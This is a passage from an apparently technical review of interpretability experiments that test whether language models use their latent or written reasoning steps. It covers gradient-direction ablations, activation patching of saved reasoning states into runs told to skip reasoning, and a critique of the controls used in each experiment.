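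It therefore helps to separate the claim that the state carries no information about the question from the claim that the answer doesn't depend on the state being there, since "placeholder" can imply both.

Reading the hidden states doesn't settle either claim. Aswal and colleagues decoded the latent positions into tokens and found correct intermediate results at 62.1% of positions in the pause-token model and 41.5% in CODI, although CODI solved many more of the problems.

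### Is use a matter of degree?

Aswal and colleagues argue that a model's use of latent steps is a matter of degree. To test this, they collected the gradients of the loss at each step over many questions and found the few directions that contained 95% of the gradients' energy. They then removed or amplified the part of each state that lay along these directions. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random directions.

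On maths, removing an average of 127 selected dimensions out of 768 cut the Coconut model's accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, almost as much as removing the internal reasoning steps entirely did. Removing the same number of random dimensions left accuracy at 34.6%.

On the puzzles, removing the sensitive directions changed none of the Coconut model's answers, but amplifying them a hundredfold changed 34.4%. Amplifying random directions changed only 1.2%, even though it probably altered the state more. The sensitive directions contained 2.6% of the state's length, so amplifying them added a vector about 2.6 times as long as the state. A random set of 12 directions would contain about 12.5% of the length, so amplifying it would add a vector almost five times as long as the one added for the sensitive directions.

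However, this result shows only that disturbing these positions can change the answer, which doesn't establish that the model normally relies on them. A perturbation 2.6 times as long as the state is far outside the usual range. At tenfold amplification, the added vector was about a quarter of the state's length, and only one of 500 answers changed. The maths results are much stronger evidence of graded use than the puzzle results.

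### Moving a written reasoning step into another run

Written reasoning has many more states to test, one for each token and layer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* tested whether any one of them could help a model that had been told not to reason:

1. Ask the model to solve a GSM8K problem step by step, and save the hidden states of its reasoning tokens.
2. Give it the same problem with an instruction to output only the final number.
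3. Replace the state at the last prompt token with one saved state from the same layer.
4. Let the model continue for up to 400 tokens, and check the last number it writes.

Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch produced the correct answer, including many that the model had got wrong with reasoning. But each problem had a very large number of attempts, and only one had to work. For example, a 150-token solution tested at 17 layers gives 2,550 patches.

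The success rate of individual patches is more useful. In Llama, it was 33.6% for tokens in the first quarter of the reasoning and 22.0% for those in the last quarter. Patches from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the numbers that go into a calculation.

In the rotation control described earlier, 20.7% of the successful patches still worked with a completely random direction, so most of these successes depended on the state's content.

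The control left out the patches that had failed, so that figure doesn't give the overall advantage of real states over random ones. Averaged over the four quarters, about 26% of real patches succeeded. The overall success rate for random vectors would be about 5% if they never worked where real ones had failed, and 21% if they worked there as often as they did where real ones had succeeded. The overall advantage could therefore be anywhere from about 6 to 21 percentage points. The researchers excluded failed patches because noise might repair some of them by chance, but a background rate has to include those chance repairs.

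### Did the patch transfer a solution or just a first word?

A successful patch may simply have made the model start reasoning. The patched Llama model was correct 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full solution and 10.8% of the time when it gave only a number. States from the first quarter of the reasoning, when most of the calculation was still to come, were the most likely to trigger a full solution.

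The results for Qwen 2.5 7B support this explanation. Patching worked best at the last layer, where 35.3% of patches succeeded. A patch there can affect only the first word of the output, for the same reason that a push after the last layer could change only the opening in Kazei's experiments. The model must have computed the rest from the problem and the text it had already generated.

In one example, a single word changed Llama's answer to a problem about how much profit someone made from renovating a house. The model's original reasoning gave the wrong answer, $120,000. When a last-layer patch made the output begin with "increases", the model went on to calculate the correct profit of $70,000.

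This explanation may not cover every success, because patches at earlier layers can transfer more than a word and Llama's best layer was 17 of 32. Two useful controls would be to force the same first word without a patch and to insert a state from the reasoning for a different problem. If either works nearly as well as the original patch, the state probably didn't contain the solution.

### When the model has already read its reasoning

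The opposite experiment starts with a run that includes written reasoning and replaces the states of the reasoning tokens. In Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, the replacements came from a run without reasoning. The researchers compared the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability, $\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}$, with the drop from patching equally many random positions elsewhere, $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. Apart from safeguards for very small drops, their score at each layer is

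$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{reasoning}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

Average scores on yes/no questions were low in all the models. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, compared with 0.0065 for Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but has no special training for reasoning. Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't prove the model ignored its reasoning, because attention may already have copied the useful information to other positions. Noise tests on prompt tokens have the same timing problem.

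Timing is a less convincing explanation when the score is zero even in the first layers, as in Qwen3-4B, because attention has had little chance to move information between positions by then. But the score is also zero whenever the control, which patches random positions that can include parts of the question, lowers the log-probability at least as much as patching the reasoning does. For example, if patching the reasoning lowers it by 2 and the control lowers it by 3, the score is zero although the reasoning mattered. Reporting the two drops separately would distinguish this case from one where neither patch had an effect.
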